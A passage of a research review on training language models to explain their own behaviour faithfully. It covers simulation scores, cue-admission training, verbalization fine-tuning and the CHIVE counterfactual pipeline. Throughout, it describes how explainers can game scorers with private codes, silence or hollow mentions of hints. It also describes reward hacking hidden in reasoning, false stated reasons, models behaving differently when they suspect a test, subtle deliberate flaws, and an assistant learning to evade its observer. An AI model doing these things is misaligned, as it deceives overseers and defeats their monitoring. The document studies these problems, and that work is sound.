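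Researchers could test for such a code by giving the text to a new model trained to rebuild activations from ordinary, human-written descriptions. If the new model did almost as well as the original partner, the text would have to convey the information in a way that other readers can use. Researchers could also replace the target model's real activation with the rebuilt one and check whether the target model behaves the same, because the average error can be low even when the rebuilt vector is missing a small part that strongly affects the output.

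A description could allow good reconstruction and still contain false statements. For example, it might say that the model suspects a trick question when the activation only represents unusual punctuation. If trick questions and unusual punctuation often occur together, the false statement would help the second model rebuild the activation. Deleting it would make the reconstruction worse, so the deletion test wouldn't expose the mistake. Researchers would have to find prompts with unusual punctuation but no trick question, and check whether the explainer still mentions one.

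### Training on the score and testing elsewhere

The most direct experiment would be to train three copies of the same explainer, one to imitate reference labels, one to maximize its simulation score, and one to maximize a combination of simulation and intervention scores. During training, researchers would use excerpts cut at random points from ordinary text and keep the simulator's parameters fixed.

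They would then test all three on new features, using simulators from other model families and paraphrasing every description into the same style. They would report each score alongside two baselines: the best score any rule could get without using the description, and the score with descriptions swapped between features. If the second copy beat the first only with its original simulator and wording, it would have learned to exploit the scoring setup. If it still scored higher after these changes, its descriptions would be better at predicting activations. Intervention tests on new prompts would show whether the descriptions also capture what the features do.

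People should take the simulator's place for some of the features, and the sample would need to be fairly large. Li and colleagues' standard errors imply that scores vary by about 30 points between features, so reliably detecting a two-point gain would take around 3,900 features per explainer if each explainer described a different set. Fewer would be needed if every explainer described the same features.

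Researchers could test how well these checks work by deliberately training explainers that cheat. They could train an explainer and a simulator together without restrictions until the two developed a code, then see whether paraphrasing the descriptions or using a new simulator exposed it. They could run the same test on an explainer that had learned to describe positions in the excerpt. If the checks missed either kind of cheating, passing them would be weak evidence that an explainer's scores reflect what its descriptions say.

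## Can language models be trained to explain answers so that others can predict them?

Researchers have used several versions of these scores to train language models that explain their own answers. Hase and colleagues got mixed results from small models in 2020, but newer methods have produced large gains in explaining planted cues. The gains are much smaller when questions change in ways the model can't predict.

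### Consistency between explanations and answers

A model may explain that sparrows can fly because all birds can, then answer that penguins can't. *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning* (Chen, Singh and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on examples that avoid this inconsistency. To create them, the researchers showed GPT-4 a question and an explanation and had it write follow-up questions that the explanation could answer. Claude 2 then answered each follow-up in line with the explanation, even if this meant writing "all birds can fly so penguins can fly".

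They measured success with precision, a score Chen and colleagues introduced in 2023. It is the share of follow-up answers that match what a simulator predicts from the explanation. Average precision rose from 66.7% to 73.3% on the four datasets used in training, a relative gain of 10.0%. On seven other datasets, the relative gain was 4.5%. Precision didn't correlate with explanation length on any of those seven, so the model probably didn't raise its score just by writing more or less.

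The training examples don't show what Llama 2 itself would have answered. Their answers follow from the explanations, even false ones, so fine-tuning can raise precision by changing the model's answers. When asked whether one superhero film came out after another, the model gave the same two release years before and after training. Precision for that explanation still rose from 0.06 to 0.95 because the model answered the follow-up questions differently. Users may well benefit from a model whose answers match its explanations, but training it to do this is different from training it to describe how it already behaved.

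Consistency can also mean that an explanation supports the model's answer more than it supports the opposite answer. Zhao and Daumé (2025), in *A Necessary Step toward Faithfulness*, studied models that judge whether online reviews are truthful or deceptive. In one case, GPT-4 cited a review's positive language as evidence that the review was truthful and also, when asked to defend the other verdict, that it was deceptive. If $M$ is the model's probability, $a$ its answer to question $q$, $\neg a$ the opposite answer and $e$ the explanation, their score is

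$$C(e)=\log\frac{M(a\mid q,e)}{M(\neg a\mid q,e)}-\log\frac{M(a\mid q)}{M(\neg a\mid q)}.$$

The score is positive if the explanation makes the model more confident in its answer. Suppose a model is 80% confident that a review is truthful, but only 70% confident when the explanation is added to the prompt. The score is then $0.85-1.39=-0.54$, so the explanation counts against the answer it is supposed to justify. Zhao and Daumé found that 62% to 86% of explanations from three families of open models were inconsistent by this measure.

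They then sampled explanations, ranked them by the score and used direct preference optimization to favor the best ones. Consistency improved by 43.1% to 292.3%, depending on the model. As a separate check on faithfulness, they measured how much the explanations helped a second model learn to imitate the first, and this improved by only 1.5% to 9.7%. The formula may account for much of the difference between these gains. Because it never changes the review, a one-sided argument for the answer could score well, and so could an explanation that only repeats the answer.

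### How Counterfactual Simulation Training works

Hase and Potts compare a model's reasoning with what the model does on a changed prompt. In one example, a forum user asks whether it was wrong to eat her husband's last donut, and the prompt includes a line saying that the user thinks the answer is no. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b answers "no" with that line and "yes" without it.

Training starts with pairs of prompts like these, which Hase and Potts create by inserting a cue into a question for the original prompt and leaving it out for the changed prompt. They wrote 12 cues, including a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key, and kept six for testing. Every question has two options, so a model that switches its answer must switch either toward the cue or away from it.

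They run the target model on both prompts and record its reasoning and answers. A second language model, the simulator, then reads the original prompt, the reasoning, the original answer and the changed prompt, and predicts the answer to the changed prompt. An outcome-only simulator does the same task without seeing the reasoning. In the donut case, it would probably predict "no" again and be wrong. If the reasoning shows that the user's opinion swayed the answer, the simulator that reads it can predict "yes". Comparing the two simulators shows whether the reasoning helped, misled or made no difference.

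When the simulator predicts incorrectly, an untrained copy of the target model rewrites the reasoning. The copy receives the prompts with and without the cue, along with the answer to each. If the cue changed the answer, the copy is instructed to argue for the answer given without the cue, state that it is switching because of the cue, and end with the answer given with the cue. If the cue made no difference, it is instructed to say so. It gets ten attempts to write reasoning that lets the simulator predict correctly.

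Finally, Hase and Potts fine-tune the target model on reasoning that passed the test, $r^+$, and reasoning that failed it, $r^-$. With $x$ as the prompt and $y^+$ and $y^-$ as the accompanying answers, the loss is

$$L=-R\log p_\theta(r^+,y^+\mid x)-\lambda R\log\left(1-p_\theta(r^-,y^-\mid x)+\epsilon\right).$$

The first term makes passing reasoning more likely and the second makes failing reasoning less likely. They set $\lambda$ to 0.4, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The weight $R$ is 5 when the reasoning made the simulator's prediction better or worse than the outcome-only prediction, and lower when it made no difference. They also train the model on its own answers to changed prompts, to stop those answers from drifting. The process runs for up to six rounds, and they record new answers in each so that the test results stay current as the model changes.

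### Gains with planted cues

With cues, the simulator's job amounts to detecting when the cue changed the answer. Plain accuracy is a poor measure of this. The training cues changed gpt-oss-120b's answers to MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, 35% of the time, so a simulator that always predicted no effect would be right 65% of the time. Hase and Potts therefore report the G-mean:

$$\text{G-mean}=\sqrt{\text{recall}\times(1-\text{false-positive rate})}.$$

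Recall is the share of cue-driven answers that the simulator detects, and the false-positive rate is the share of other answers that it wrongly attributes to the cue. Always predicting no effect gives a G-mean of zero because recall is zero. Always predicting an effect also gives zero, because the false-positive rate is 100%. Flipping a coin gives a G-mean of 50%.

Training raised gpt-oss-120b's G-mean by 31 to 48 points on four datasets covering logical inference, ethics and law. The outcome-only simulator's score hardly changed, so the gain came from the reasoning rather than from answers becoming easier to predict. On the logical inference dataset, SNLI, recall rose from 12% to 87% while the false-positive rate stayed below 3%. Those figures imply a G-mean gain of almost 60 points, more than any gain Hase and Potts report, so they may have averaged the two measures differently.

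In its reasoning about the donut, the trained model first concludes that eating it was wrong. It then writes, "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective", and answers "no". The original reasoning described the act as minor and did not mention that the user's opinion had changed the answer.

The skill carried over to new cues and new subjects. G-mean on MMLU reached 81% on the six cues that Hase and Potts held out for testing. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, trained only on MMLU questions with cues, gained 28 to 47 points on science, ethics and medical questions. Bigger models improved more with training. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both began at 35% on new cues, which is worse than a coin flip because their reasoning so rarely revealed the cue, and rose to 61% and 70% respectively. Training usually lowered accuracy on the questions themselves by no more than one or two points.

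### Prompting, rewriting and reinforcement learning

Asking a model for faithful reasoning would be easier than training it. Hase and Potts tried four prompts on Qwen3-235B, which asked for general principles, an exhaustive account, reasoning that met Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, or reasoning that would pass a simulation test described in the prompt. Describing the test worked best and raised G-mean by 11.1 points, compared with 35.9 from training. For gpt-oss-120b, they raised the reasoning effort instead, which made little difference. Without training, Qwen3-235B can therefore recognize some of the cues that affect it, but it doesn't report most of them when asked.

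Hase and Potts also compared their method with reinforcement learning that sampled eight responses per prompt and used no rewriting. With rewriting, G-mean reached 78% in two hours, while reinforcement learning took more than ten hours. On new cues, reinforcement learning stalled at about 67%, compared with 81% for rewriting. The comparison favored reinforcement learning, because it used the type of simulator that suited reinforcement learning best.

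Reinforcement learning also lengthened the average chain of thought from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left it at 133. Hase and Potts suggest that longer reasoning happened to be more faithful among the model's samples, and that the reward strengthened this link. That is the causal kind of Goodhart's law. The rewriting results show that the extra words weren't needed. Reinforcement learning can't reward an admission until the model happens to write one, whereas the rewriter can supply it from the start.

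Rewriting has its own weakness. The developer dictates the form of the admission, so a model could learn to argue for one answer, blame the cue and switch, without describing how it really weighed the two. On a legal question about arson, the trained Qwen3-235B first argues for option A and then says it will defer to the Stanford neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, who supposedly favors B. A reader could correctly predict from this that the model answers A without the cue, but it is harder to tell whether the model had really worked out A before deferring. The low false-positive rate on SNLI shows that gpt-oss-120b learned when to make the admission, not just how to write it.

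### Generic changes and dissuading cues

Hase and Potts ran a separate version of the training in which a language model wrote the changed questions. The model might replace "most" with "least" or name a different substance. They kept only questions where the target model and the simulator disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator couldn't do well by giving its own answer.

Simulator accuracy rose by only about two points. The advantage from reading the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on SNLI and from 1.5 to 3 points on a dataset about justice. On the everyday ethics and law datasets, the outcome-only simulator also improved, so the gain there came mostly from the answers becoming more predictable, not from the reasoning. There was no gain on MMLU.

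In another experiment, Hase and Potts moved the cue from the original prompt to the changed one, so the model had to explain how it would react to a cue it hadn't seen and could only guess at. Reasoning about a leaked answer key, for example, was useless if the changed prompt quoted a professor. Hase and Potts think the same problem may explain the small gains on generic changes.

Unpredictable tests prevent an explainer from just listing the answers to the tests it expects, but they also make it harder for the model to learn what to explain, because it can't anticipate what will change. A general account of how it decides would solve both problems, but the two-point improvement suggests that this training mostly didn't produce one. Training on cues also didn't help with generic changes, nor did training on generic changes help with cues.

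Training also did little for cues that argue against an option, such as a code comment that marked an option as incorrect and not to be shown to the model. These dissuading cues changed Qwen3-235B's answers 18% of the time, nearly as often as persuading cues did (22%). Training raised G-mean from 34% to 72% for persuading cues, but only from 53% to 57% for dissuading ones. The model learned its training examples perfectly but couldn't apply what it had learned to new questions, even though Hase and Potts trained and tested it on the same four dissuading cues.

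They suspect that language models handle negation badly. The result also casts some doubt on what Qwen learned from the persuading cues. With two options, evidence against A is evidence for B, so a model that could tell which part of the prompt had changed its answer should be able to report either kind of evidence. Qwen may instead have learned to notice when its answer matches one that somebody has endorsed.

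### Rewarding a mention only when it is true

Cheah and colleagues rewarded explanations without the simulator. An explanation received a reward of 1 if it mentioned an inserted word or hint that had changed the answer, or left out one that hadn't, and 0 otherwise. For each prompt, they sampled 16 explanations and reinforced those that scored above the group's average.

They evaluate the trained model with the correlation between influence and mention, which can be very different from the average reward. Take an invented set of 100 explanations:

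| | Explanation mentions the insertion | Explanation doesn't mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion changed the answer | 30 | 10 |
| Insertion didn't change the answer | 10 | 50 |

For two yes-or-no variables, the correlation is the product of the matching cells minus the product of the mismatched cells, divided by the square root of the product of the row and column totals:

$$\frac{30\cdot50-10\cdot10}{\sqrt{40\cdot60\cdot40\cdot60}}=\frac{1400}{2400}\approx0.58.$$

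The average reward is 0.8, since 80 of the 100 explanations are correct. If 80% of insertions have no effect, an explainer that never mentions any insertion also earns 0.8, although its explanations carry no information about influence. The correlation formula then gives zero divided by zero, because mentions never vary, and the correlation is usually counted as zero.

Silence can even beat an informative explainer. Let $\pi$ be the share of insertions that change the answer, and let $t$ and $f$ be how often the explainer mentions an insertion that did and didn't change it. The explainer's average reward minus the reward for silence is

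$$\pi t-(1-\pi)f.$$

Suppose an explainer mentions 70% of influential insertions and 25% of inert ones ($t=0.7$, $f=0.25$). Its explanations clearly carry some information about its own decisions. If only 20% of insertions are influential, it scores 0.06 less than it would by staying silent, and training would push it toward silence. If half are influential, it scores 0.225 more than silence would. With this even split, any explainer that mentions influential insertions more often than inert ones scores higher than it would by mentioning nothing or everything.

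Cheah and colleagues balance their data for this reason. They keep generating insertions until the rarer kind makes up half of the planned dataset, then discard surplus examples of the other kind at random. They do this for the training questions, the test questions and the two datasets used only for testing. But the balance is based on the untrained model's answers, so the data could become unbalanced as training changes the model.

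The table shows the correlations they obtained. The last column tests a model that trained only on the other type of insertion.

| Model and insertion | Before training | After training | After training, new datasets | After training on the other type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, random words | 0.048 | 0.536 | 0.070 | 0.178 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hints | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.246 | 0.057 |
| Qwen3 8B, random words | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.093 | 0.208 |
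| Qwen3 8B, hints | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.691 | 0.069 |

The training works on questions like those used in training. The abstract's figure of 0.691 overstates how reliable it is on new datasets, because that figure is the best of four results. Neither model did much better than chance with random words on new datasets.

Cheah and colleagues' text and detailed results also disagree about transfer. In the text, they attribute the 0.178 to a Llama model that trained on random words and could then report some hints, which they take as a sign that it had learned an abstract rule. In the detailed results, the 0.178 comes from training on hints and testing on random words, while training on random words gave 0.057 on hints, about the same as no training. Some transfer did occur, but the argument for an abstract rule relied on transfer from random words to hints, which is the harder direction.

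Cheah and colleagues also used supervised learning to train the models to answer "Yes" or "No" when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. Qwen's predictions for random words had a correlation of 0.552 with the truth. But when these models were asked to explain their answers, they still gave generic explanations that didn't name the influences they had learned to detect. So developers who want faithful explanations probably have to reward the explanations themselves.

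### What the two gaming checks can miss

Cheah and colleagues ran two checks for gaming and found that explanations became shorter but didn't copy more of the prompt. They point out that shorter explanations may leave out context that a human overseer needs.

Neither check tests what the mention means. The reward counts an explanation as mentioning an insertion if it contains the inserted word or a variant of it. In one example, a colleague's hint changes Qwen's answer to C. The trained model argues for C on the merits and adds, "The colleague's answer of C is correct." This explanation gets the full reward because it contains the word "colleague". A reader would conclude that the model agrees with the colleague and wrongly expect it to answer C without the hint.

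An explainer could therefore raise its score by naming influential hints without admitting that they had any influence. Cheah and colleagues don't report how often this happened. A simulator like the one Hase and Potts use would give such an explanation no credit if the simulator predicted C, so running one on a sample of the trained explanations would be a simple way to estimate the frequency. Word matching can also score explanations too low, because it misses synonyms and paraphrases.

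### Training explainers on unseen cases

*Directly Optimizing Natural Language Explanations for Behavioral Faithfulness* (Malladi and Srivastava, ICML 2026) trains an 8-billion-parameter explainer, OPeX, to describe how another model classifies inputs. The training uses the same kind of reinforcement learning that Cheah and colleagues used, with two rewards. Recoverability measures whether an explanation reproduces the target model's predictions on examples the explainer has seen. Simulatability measures whether it predicts the target's behavior on new examples.

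OPeX scored about 0.99 on recoverability and 0.85 on simulatability, outperforming much larger models and explanations written by people. The simulatability score is more informative, because an explainer could score well on recoverability by describing the examples it was shown one by one. The gap suggests that some of what OPeX writes fits those examples but not the target's general behavior.

OPeX was trained on these measures, so a good result is somewhat expected. The user study is better evidence. People who read OPeX's explanations classified examples 15% more accurately than people given competent alternatives. An explainer that exploited an automated scorer wouldn't particularly be expected to help people, so the gains are unlikely to come from a private code.

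### Teaching admission before reinforcement learning

Models can also stop admitting that they used a cue when later training rewards them for exploiting it. *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Turpin, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model would keep admitting this. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through a strategy that the developer didn't intend.

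They first fine-tuned a model to acknowledge when cues pointing to wrong answers had influenced it, which they call verbalization fine-tuning. They then trained it with reinforcement learning, using new cues to mark the wrong answers that would earn a high reward. Siegel and Turpin explain that if a prompt said a Stanford professor believed the answer was A, the model learned that A would earn a high reward even if it was incorrect. A model trained this way without verbalization fine-tuning writes reasoning that defends A and doesn't disclose that it chose A for the reward.

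*Beyond the Black Box* (Siegel, 2025), a summary from the AI company Scale AI, reports that the method raised the rate at which models announced such shortcuts from 11% to 94%. The models still exploit the cues, but a monitor that reads their reasoning can detect it. This is some evidence that honest reporting can survive later training. However, the cues in the second stage rewarded particular answers and didn't by themselves penalize admitting to a shortcut. If the later reward also depended on how the reasoning sounded, as an approval reward does, the models might stop admitting to shortcuts.

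Hase and Potts compared verbalization fine-tuning with their own method on gpt-oss-120b and MMLU. Their method raised G-mean by 27 points, while verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5, with lower recall and a higher false-positive rate. The comparison isn't independent. It also omits the reinforcement learning stage for which Turpin and colleagues designed verbalization fine-tuning, so it provides little evidence about which method would work better under reinforcement learning.

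The two methods also differ in what counts as success. In verbalization fine-tuning, a language model judges whether the response explicitly acknowledges that the cue was a significant part of the reasoning. The judge's instructions reject a response that does its own analysis and then notes that the cue agrees, so it should reject the sentence about the colleague. But the judge reads only the response and doesn't check it against the model's behavior. The other method requires the simulator's prediction to match an answer the model actually gave, which penalizes false admissions as well as missing ones.

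### Which ways of gaming remain

Fluent prose alone earns little reward under any of the newer methods. Silence also earns little if the data is balanced or the developer judges the results by G-mean. The simulator and the balanced reward also penalize admitting to everything. This removes the easiest strategies, including the one that works best under approval training.

With planted cues, an explanation can still reveal the answer, although a plain admission of the cue's influence can also reveal it and be honest. Generic changes largely prevent explanations from revealing the answer, but the gains on them are only about two points.

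The most serious remaining problem is that models can learn the developer's interventions and little else. Training on cues did not help with generic changes, and training on random words barely helped with hints. These models developed narrow skills without needing to cheat. Training on a wide mixture of changes might produce a broader skill.

There is less evidence on exploiting the simulator. Anyone should be able to understand plain admissions, and the user study for OPeX supports this. But how an explanation is presented can also affect its score. Hong and Roth (2026) compared models' own reasons with importance scores turned into sentences, and found that format and level of detail affected how well a language model could predict answers. Training could exploit these effects without making the content more accurate.

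Some of the gain could also come from changes in the answers, as the film example shows. Hase and Potts chose a weight of 5 partly because higher values can make the model more easily influenced by cues.

Even a well-trained explainer may raise many false alarms, because most details of an ordinary prompt don't change the answer. If a cue decides the answer in 1% of 10,000 prompts, an explainer with 87% recall and a 3% false-positive rate would catch 87 of the 100 real cases and wrongly flag 297 others, so more than three-quarters of its alarms would be false. Training on balanced data prevents the model from scoring well by never reporting an influence, but it also shows the model far more influential cues than it would meet in practice. Developers should therefore report what share of reported influences would be real if cues mattered only as often as they do in practice. To do that, they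 would first have to estimate how often influences that nobody planted change the answer.

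## Do the gains carry over to causes that nobody planted?

Users mostly want explanations of behavior whose cause nobody knows in advance, such as a strange coding mistake. But an explainer trained on planted cues may learn to report only that kind of cause. Hase and Potts found poor transfer, as did Cheah and colleagues, which is consistent with this worry.

Developers have to find causes that nobody planted before they can train on them, and most random edits to a prompt change nothing of interest. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) introduces a pipeline called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits) that automates the search.

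### How CHIVE finds a cause

The target model answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. An AI agent, usually Claude Opus 4.6, then screens the responses for unexpected behavior that occurs at least 30% of the time. It writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behavior, and another model uses it to count the behavior in every later batch of responses. Next, the agent investigates possible causes by making 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and collecting new responses to each. Finally, a judge model checks how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and Karvonen and colleagues discard investigations with weak support.

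In one investigation, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random fraction by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`, so `randomNum(10, 2)` returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 and made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30.

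Other edits helped narrow down the cause. With the names `upper` and `lower`, Gemma still got the range wrong 57% of the time. Removing the rest of the script left the error rate at 93%, so the surrounding code wasn't responsible. Adding a comment that explained what the two parameters did only reduced the rate to 73%. Gemma had traced each step of the arithmetic correctly, but names that suggest a range apparently influenced its answer more than the arithmetic did.

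The pipeline can also expose a false explanation. Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on a list of 14 television shows, in all 30 responses. In its written reasoning, it gave the show's popularity as the reason. When the agent moved the show to the end of the list, Qwen chose it only four times.

Karvonen and colleagues don't treat the agent's explanations as ground truth, because many are probably wrong in part or incomplete. They use the measured results instead. Each result becomes a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. If $r_0$ is the original rate and $r_1$ is the rate after the edit, the label is

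$$\text{label}=\begin{cases}\text{true} & \text{if } |r_1-r_0|\ge 0.50,\\ \text{false} & \text{if } |r_1-r_0|\le 0.15,\end{cases}$$

and they drop results in between. Renaming the parameters to `a` and `b` changed the rate by 83 points, so that claim is true.

The wide gap makes the labels less likely to reflect chance. If an edit had no effect on a behavior that occurs half the time, two batches of 30 responses would still differ by 50 percentage points or more about once in 7,000 comparisons. To save money, Karvonen and colleagues used batches of 10 for training data, which raises that rate to about 4%. Each investigation then cost about $0.90, and 28,330 of them cost about $26,000.

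The false claims aren't obviously false, because the agent considered each one promising enough to test. For the evaluation data, Karvonen and colleagues also removed claims that had a vague mechanism, relied on edits that changed several things at once, or had results they couldn't reproduce. This makes the test fairer but favors causes that are easy to state. The researchers note that more capable target models had fewer behaviors with such causes.

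### Predicting and explaining

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5 397B in two separate ways. In prediction training, the model saw one of its own responses followed by a claim about an edit, and learned to answer "Yes" or "No". In explanation training, it learned to write the agent's full report, including the causes, the supporting experiments and the failed hypotheses. Opus investigated Qwen3-8B, so that model's gains might come from imitating a stronger one. Qwen3.5 397B investigated itself, which avoids this problem.

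Karvonen and colleagues found that prediction training substantially improved both models over their untrained versions on new investigations. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen true claim a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5. They also compared the trained models with Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts. On new WildChat investigations, the smaller model scored 0.001 below Opus and the larger one 0.013 above, and neither difference was statistically significant. Both also came within 0.03 of Opus on conversations generated by PETRI, an automated auditing tool whose scenarios were not in the training data.

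They then tested both models on planted cues, which neither had trained on. One set of prompts contained a user's opinion about a moral dispute, and the other cues such as a professor's opinion in MMLU exam questions. In every case, the model had given the answer that the cue suggested. A prediction was correct if it identified whether removing the cue would change the answer. An explanation was correct if it attributed the answer to the cue only when the cue had changed it. The table shows the percentage correct, calculated from the reported true- and false-positive rates. Removing the cue would change the answer in half of each set, so chance is 50%.

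| Model and cue | Prediction, untrained | Prediction, trained | Explanation, untrained | Explanation, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, user's opinion | 50.0 | 86.5 | 50.0 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, exam cues | 50.0 | 65.0 | 54.0 | 50.5 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, user's opinion | 50.0 | 55.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3.5 397B, exam cues | 59.0 | 72.0 | 67.5 | 70.5 |

Prediction improved in all four rows. The smaller model answered "Yes" to nearly everything before training, and afterward it beat Opus on the user's opinion (86.5% against 77.5%). The larger model rarely answered "Yes" even after training, so its percentages understate how well it could rank the cases. The exam results are harder to interpret because the answer was more likely to be correct when a cue made no difference, so a predictor could do well by knowing the exam subject rather than the model.

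A predictor might also learn shortcuts from how the claims describe the edits, for example if edits that delete whole paragraphs usually matter. The cue tests are good evidence that such shortcuts don't explain all of the gains, because every claim in those tests describes the same kind of edit, the removal of a cue. But the claims also state how often the model gave the cued answer, and that rate alone could help the predictor.

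Explanation training failed for the smaller model, which learned to mention the user's opinion but not to tell when it mattered. It cited the opinion as the cause in 84% of the cases where it mattered and 82% of the cases where it didn't, up from 1% of each before training. The larger model did better, citing the opinion in 61% and 31% of these cases, and its overall accuracy across both kinds of cue rose from 59% to 68%. Opus scored 64% when asked to explain the same answers, because it cited the user's opinion every time.

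### Explanations that mislead strong readers

Karvonen and colleagues also measured whether explanations of unplanted behavior helped five simulators judge the claims. The simulators ranged from Gemma 3 12B to Opus 4.8. Explanations from the untrained models didn't help, although Mayne and colleagues had found gains for all 18 of their models. The difference may come from the tasks, since Mayne and colleagues mostly used simple choices about structured records. After explanation training, the explanations helped the weakest simulators but made the strongest ones less accurate. According to Karvonen and colleagues, the trained models confidently described specific experiments and were often wrong.

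The same explanation can have opposite effects because the simulators start from different levels. In the earlier model of a simulator that follows the explanation a fraction $\lambda$ of the time, with accuracy $p$ when it does and $a$ when it doesn't, the explanation changes accuracy by

$$\lambda(p-a).$$

With $p=0.65$ and $\lambda=0.5$, a weak simulator that starts at 55% gains 5 points, while a strong one that starts at 75% loses 5. This assumes the strong simulator can't recognize a bad explanation, which seems to have been true often enough to matter here.

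This is a serious problem for using simulatability as a reward. Weak simulators are cheaper to run, but a developer who used one could see the reward rise while the explanations became worse than useless to a better-informed reader. The simulator should therefore be at least as good at predicting the target as the people or systems that will use the explanations.

### What the contrast says about gaming

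The false details look like a side effect of imitation. The model wasn't gaming a causal score, because nobody rewarded these explanations for helping a simulator. The agent ran experiments and reported figures from them, such as an error rate that falls from 87% to 3%. The explainer can't run the experiments but still has to write a report with figures, so it probably learned to invent results of the right kind, much as approval training can teach a model to write convincing reasons.

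A yes-or-no prediction gives a model much less room to do this, because the measured result determines the correct answer and persuasive detail doesn't improve the score. Since both kinds of training used the same investigations, the difference in their results supports the advocates' claim that checking an output against behavior works better than teaching a model to produce good-looking text. It doesn't show that a causal reward would work for prose, because Karvonen and colleagues never trained an explainer with one.

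The explanation task was also harder, because an explainer has to find the cause among many details in a long conversation, while a predictor only has to judge a cause that someone else proposes. Karvonen and colleagues also found scoring less reliable when they used a language model to judge whether explanations were correct. Untrained models often wrote longer explanations with more guesses, which made them more likely to name the right cause somewhere. On a subset of investigations with one clear trigger, such as a specific phrase, all the models with explanation training named the trigger more often than before, which suggests they learned something about causes. But the same pipeline produced both the training reports and the answers for this test, so Karvonen and colleagues treat the result as preliminary.

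A user has to know which edit to ask about, so accurate predictions can't replace explanations. A developer might combine the two by having one model propose several causes and a trained predictor rank them. Proposing causes may be the easier part. Karvonen and colleagues gave two older Opus models descriptions of four odd behaviors from the work on natural-language autoencoders, but not the published causes. For every behavior, both models named the published cause among their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. Four behaviors are too few to establish this in general, but the combination would be fairly easy to test.

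### Tools that read activations

The claims can also test explainers that read a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues had Opus 4.8 judge claims about Gemma from the transcript alone, or with up to five queries to one of three tools. The tools were an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations; a natural-language autoencoder; and a sparse autoencoder with a written description of each feature.

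None of the tools helped. Opus had an AUROC of 0.814 with the transcript alone, 0.810 with the activation oracle, 0.808 with the natural-language autoencoder and 0.812 with the sparse autoencoder. Allowing more queries made no difference, and the tools didn't help on Qwen3-8B or with GPT-5.5 as the predictor either. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much worse with the natural-language autoencoder, falling from 0.793 to 0.654.

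Opus did use the tools' outputs. With the natural-language autoencoder, it changed its answer on 16% of true claims and 10% of false ones, mostly toward "no effect". Its accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on true claims and rose from 74% to 81% on false ones, so the changes roughly canceled out.

In an earlier run, Gemma looked up the Twitch channel "xqc" for a user who hadn't named a channel. It had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that setting stopped the behavior. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, and xqc is one. After reading the descriptions, Opus lowered its estimate of the probability that the setting mattered from 56% to 32%.

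Karvonen and colleagues think the main problem is that the outputs describe the edited part of the prompt and the behavior but almost never connect them. A language model judge found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues were more common, but adding them to Opus's transcript-only predictions raised AUROC by just 0.001, so they mostly repeated information already in the transcript.

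The tools had done well in earlier tests, where researchers fine-tuned a model to have a hidden quirk. Such a quirk is easy to spot because it often appears in the activations as a concept that isn't in the prompt. With natural behavior, the cause is already in the prompt, among many other things the model represents. Training could also be part of the problem, because the reconstruction objective doesn't directly reward a natural-language autoencoder for identifying what the behavior depends on.

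The test covers only tools that read activations. Karvonen and colleagues excluded tools that change activations, because changing them comes close to running the experiment that the predictor is supposed to predict. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, they still see value in the tools they tested as evidence about internal states, but recommend treating causal claims based on those tools as only suggestive.

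### Causes that no prompt edit can isolate

Every CHIVE label comes from editing a prompt. A developer who can make the edit can also run the edited prompt, and doesn't need a model to predict the result. Explanations would be most valuable where no clean edit exists.

A commentary posted with the forum summary of *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments* gives two examples of causes that would be hard to test. A model might avoid causing harm because it suspects that it is being tested. Researchers would have to make the scenario look real to check this, which is very hard if the scenario gives the model a chance to kill someone. A model might also deliberately give answers with flaws too subtle for people to notice, so nobody could write the yes-or-no question needed to count them.

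CHIVE also leaves out rarer behaviors. If a behavior occurs in 30% of responses, an edit that eliminates it lowers the rate by only 30 points, which is too little for a true label. Other causes lie in the target's training. When Qwen or Gemma falls back on a memorized habit, edits can show which prompts trigger it but not where it came from.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses CHIVE data to train for a wider range of questions. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a second role, called the observer, that answers questions about its own behavior as an assistant. After supervised training, they used reinforcement learning on 4,520 CHIVE questions and a set of multiple-choice questions about the assistant's responses. For each CHIVE question, the observer gives a probability $p$ that the behavior will occur after an edit. If $y$ is the measured rate, slightly adjusted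 because it comes from only ten responses, the reward is

$$1-(p-y)^2.$$

The observer gets the highest average score by reporting the rate it expects. If the rate is 0.2, an answer of 0.2 scores 1, a noncommittal 0.5 scores 0.91 and an overconfident 0 scores 0.96.

The researchers then tested the observer on five kinds of problem outside its training data, including lying, cheating on coding tasks and giving in to a user's opinion. Reinforcement learning raised its average AUROC from 0.719 to 0.823 when it reasoned before answering. This is encouraging, although the multiple-choice questions may account for some of the gain. The observer scored 0.907 when answering without reasoning, but the researchers calculated that score differently, from the probabilities of its possible answers. They didn't evaluate its free-form answers, so the gap between predicting and explaining remains. They also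 advise against using the observer's reports to train the assistant, which might learn to evade it.

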